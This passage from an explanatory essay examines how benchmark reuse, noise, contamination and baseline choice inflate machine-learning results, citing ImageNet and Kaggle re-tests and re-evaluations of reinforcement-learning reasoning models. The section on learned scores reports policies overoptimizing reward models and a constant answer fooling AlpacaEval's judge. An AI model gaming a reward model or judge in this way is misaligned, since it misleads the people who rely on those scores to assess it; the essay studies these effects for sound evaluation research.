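2. Shared code lets any researcher rerun the best result within minutes and then change one part of it.
3. A public leaderboard attracts competitors and quickly shows them which changes helped.
4. Researchers copy the changes that helped, so small improvements accumulate.

Donoho calls the combination of shared data, shared code and open contests "frictionless reproducibility", and considers it a more fundamental cause of recent progress than deep learning. If any of the three is missing, the process stalls. In the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, teams had common data and a leaderboard but did not have to share code, so others could not build directly on their work. Chatbot Arena has the same limitation when companies enter models without revealing how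 they trained them. The recent papers on Reddit summaries have shared data and code but no agreed score.

### Why rising scores do not prove the argument

Word error rates fell sharply under DARPA's program, and predictions of protein structure improved over three decades of regular contests. But computing power, data and investment also grew. Donoho estimates that the world's computing capacity is perhaps 10,000 times what it was when smartphones first appeared. No one has compared the same field with and without a shared benchmark, so the size of the benchmark's effect is unknown.

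Some of Donoho's examples also suggest that fast progress does not need all three ingredients. Several DARPA contests allowed teams to keep their methods secret. Virologists designed COVID-19 vaccine candidates within days after the virus's genetic sequence was published, using shared data and code but no leaderboard.

A rising score can also reflect luck or adaptation to the test. Donoho concedes that random tweaks can win a close contest through noise, and relies on other researchers to examine the winning method afterwards. But researchers do not always choose methods for their quality. Donoho says that Seurat, a package for analyzing gene activity in single cells, became almost compulsory in its field largely because it was easy to use. Defaults in RLHF libraries can spread in the same way.

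Better evidence of progress would be a gain that remains on new data that nobody has used for tuning.

### How reusing a test can inflate scores

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sets of random answers. The best set will score about 51.6% by luck. The contestant can do much better by reversing every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then taking a majority vote on each question across all 1,000 sets. The combined answers will score about 60% on this test, but still only 50% on new questions.

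The two results differ because of adaptivity, meaning that earlier scores influence later submissions. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts this with designing all the models before testing any of them, which is fairly safe on a large test set. Scores can then be inflated by roughly √(ln i / N) for i models and N test examples. With adaptive submissions, the inflation can reach the order of √(i / N), according to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021). For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 examples, these expressions equal 0.026 and 0.32. The exact inflation also depends on a constant factor, but the adaptive figure is 12 times as large and grows much faster with further submissions.

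Researchers read published scores before designing their next model. When *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* appeared in 2019, they had already reported hundreds of results on the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, the main image-recognition benchmark. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reported a problem at Kaggle, a company that runs data-analysis contests, where entries often did significantly worse on a final, unused test than on the public leaderboard.

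### New test sets for ImageNet and Kaggle

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked for this damage in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a second ImageNet test set. They collected 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr, the original source, in a similar period, and gave paid workers nearly the same labeling instructions. Then they tested models from a decade of research on both sets.

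| Model | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new test than on the old one, a loss of about five years of progress, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images that many more researchers had used for tuning, the figure was 1.7. Overfitting should have had the opposite effect, hurting the newest models most, because their developers had seen the most earlier results.

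The drop was probably mainly because the new images were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same pool, keeping images that more of the workers had matched to the label. Average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set for one and 2.1 points higher for the other. All three new sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points depending on which was used. An ImageNet score is therefore a poor guide to a model's accuracy on other photographs, even though it ranks models well.

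The experiment could not rule out overfitting that lowered every model's score by about the same number of points. Kaggle contests allow a cleaner comparison because their public and final tests come from the same dataset. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 of these contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. It covers far more contests than the 2014 warning was based on, so it is better evidence of what usually happens.

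Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small effect. Researchers mostly act on results that clearly beat the previous best, so they learn less from the test than the contestant with random answers. The models they try are also similar and make many of the same mistakes, which leaves fewer ways to fit the test by chance. The 2019 paper on multiple classes adds that overfitting is harder when each question has many possible answers, as on ImageNet.

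Later experiments support this account. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 image and language models and used test scores to choose settings such as the learning rate. This inflated the scores, but usually by less than other sources of noise, and the ranking barely changed as long as every model was treated the same way. A model tuned on the test set still had an unfair advantage over one that was not. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined cases where further search picks settings that look better in validation but do worse on new data, and found no such overtuning in about 60% of searches.

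Fregonara and colleagues also trained models directly on the test examples, which scored between 98.9% and 100%. Choosing among a few dozen settings therefore optimizes for the test much less strongly than adjusting all of a model's weights to fit it.

### When the score comes from a learned model

Preference training lacks several of the conditions that protected ImageNet and Kaggle.

| | Image and Kaggle contests | Training against a reward model |
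|---|---|---|
| Feedback | One score per submission | One score per response, often more than 100,000 in a run |
| What the feedback changes | The researcher's next design | The policy's weights |
| Basis of the score | Recorded answers | A model's predictions, including its errors |

The last row matters most. An image classifier can gain an undeserved point only on a particular test image, and that point disappears on a new test set. A reward model or LLM judge may make the same error on almost any prompt. The constant answer that AlpacaEval's judge wrongly preferred would probably also win on 805 new questions. To reveal the problem, researchers repeating Recht and colleagues' experiment would need different judges, preferably people, as well as new prompts.

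Rankings by measured reward are also less reliable. On ImageNet, models that scored higher on the old test almost always scored higher on the new one. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the policy with the higher measured reward was worse once overoptimization had set in.

The risk is smaller when researchers use the score only to compare finished models. RewardBench also has fixed labels, so reusing it is more like reusing ImageNet. But it offers only two responses per prompt, and preference benchmarks are small. Under the √(i / N) rule, the same number of adaptive submissions could inflate a score ten times as much on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts as on ImageNet's 50,000 images. This is a worst case, and the RewardBench results suggest that actual overfitting was modest.

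### Whether the test measures the right thing

A benchmark can rank models consistently and still measure something other than what its name suggests. Construct validity is the extent to which a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. The new ImageNet test could show that one classifier labeled Flickr photographs better than another, but not that it would read medical scans better.

Benchmark results determine which ideas receive attention in machine learning. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes beating the best previous score as the main justification for a new algorithm in the field. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) summarizes critics' arguments that fixed tests narrow research goals, encourage gaming and give a misleading picture of what models can do, especially in comparisons with people.

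The choice of standard test can also determine which method looks best. *The Benchmark Lottery* is named for the idea that a method can appear superior for reasons other than its merit, such as which tasks researchers happen to use. In the SimPO experiments, for example, a different method came first on each of AlpacaEval 2, TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

A method that wins early can also keep its advantage. AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest brought enormous investment to deep learning. Donoho argues that a different design could have produced the same jump in accuracy, and that researchers would then have spent the decade improving that one. If so, a benchmark can speed up progress while chance partly determines which methods researchers develop.

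Contamination also threatens validity, because a model that saw a benchmark's problems during training may recall the answers instead of reasoning. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, showed models only the first 80% of each problem's text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gave the correct answer to 58% of the problems in MATH-500, an older test, but to none in AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition. A Llama 3 model scored 2.8% on MATH-500 and 0% on AIME 2025. Qwen models had no consistent advantage at completing general-knowledge questions, so their training data most likely contained many of the older mathematics problems.

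### Re-evaluations of reinforcement learning for reasoning

Researchers have also rerun published results for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These studies mainly cover mathematics rather than human preferences, so reward model errors cannot explain the discrepancies they found.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, began by measuring the noise in benchmark scores. On AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, a model's score could vary by up to 15 points across 20 runs that differed only in the random seed. Changing the hardware moved one model's score by 8 points. The team then tested published models under the same conditions and averaged ten runs on each AIME test. Tu and colleagues made a similar comparison with 32 answers to each question. The table shows three models that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter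 version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Published, AIME 2024 | Hochlehnert and colleagues, AIME 2024 | Tu and colleagues, AIME 2024 | Hochlehnert and colleagues, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 28.7% | | 22.3% |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% | 24.7% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% | 24.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% | 30.3% |

Open-RS3's large published gain almost disappeared. DeepScaleR also scored lower than published, but it still scored about 8 points above the starting model on both competitions.

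Oat-Zero, a model trained with Dr. GRPO, scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 with a single answer to each question. Hochlehnert and colleagues later measured 28.0%, although differences in prompts and other settings may account for some of the gap. The Qwen model it started from scored 20.7% before this training. On AIME 2025 the two models scored almost the same, at 8.8% and 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such results as overfitting to the older test. The newer questions may also have been too hard for a model of this size to show an improvement.

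The choice of baseline also changes the conclusion. Reinforcement learning clearly improved Oat-Zero's starting model, raising its MATH-500 score from 64.3% to 79.4%, but Qwen's own instruction-tuned version was already available and scored 82.9%. Open Reasoner Zero, trained from a different Qwen model, beat the instruction-tuned version on five of the six tests.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning gave more reliable gains than reinforcement learning, and that these gains also held on AIME 2025. The supervised models learned from solutions written by stronger models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

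Tu and colleagues compared 14 published scores with their own measurements and found that 8 of the published scores were higher and 6 were lower. Some of the differences came from the number of attempts. If a trained model gets many attempts at a problem and its baseline gets one, the comparison partly measures the effect of the extra attempts.

A model can also appear more capable because it declines to answer less often. On one set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a related model trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was nearly equal, at 17.4% and 17.1%. Tu and colleagues still consider reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards effective, but they want developers to match the number of attempts, report how often models decline to answer, and check for contamination before claiming that reasoning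 has improved.

Noise can make a model appear to improve without any training. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an unchanged Qwen3-8B twice on 60 competition problems, allowing 128 attempts per problem each time. In the second round, the model solved 7 of the 25 problems it had failed on every attempt in the first. These counted as new abilities by a measure used in earlier research. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the untrained model several times and counting only gains larger than the differences between those tests. Researchers could apply the same control to win rates by having a judge score several sets of responses from the same policy. This would show how much of a reported gain could be noise, but would not detect a consistent bias in the judge.
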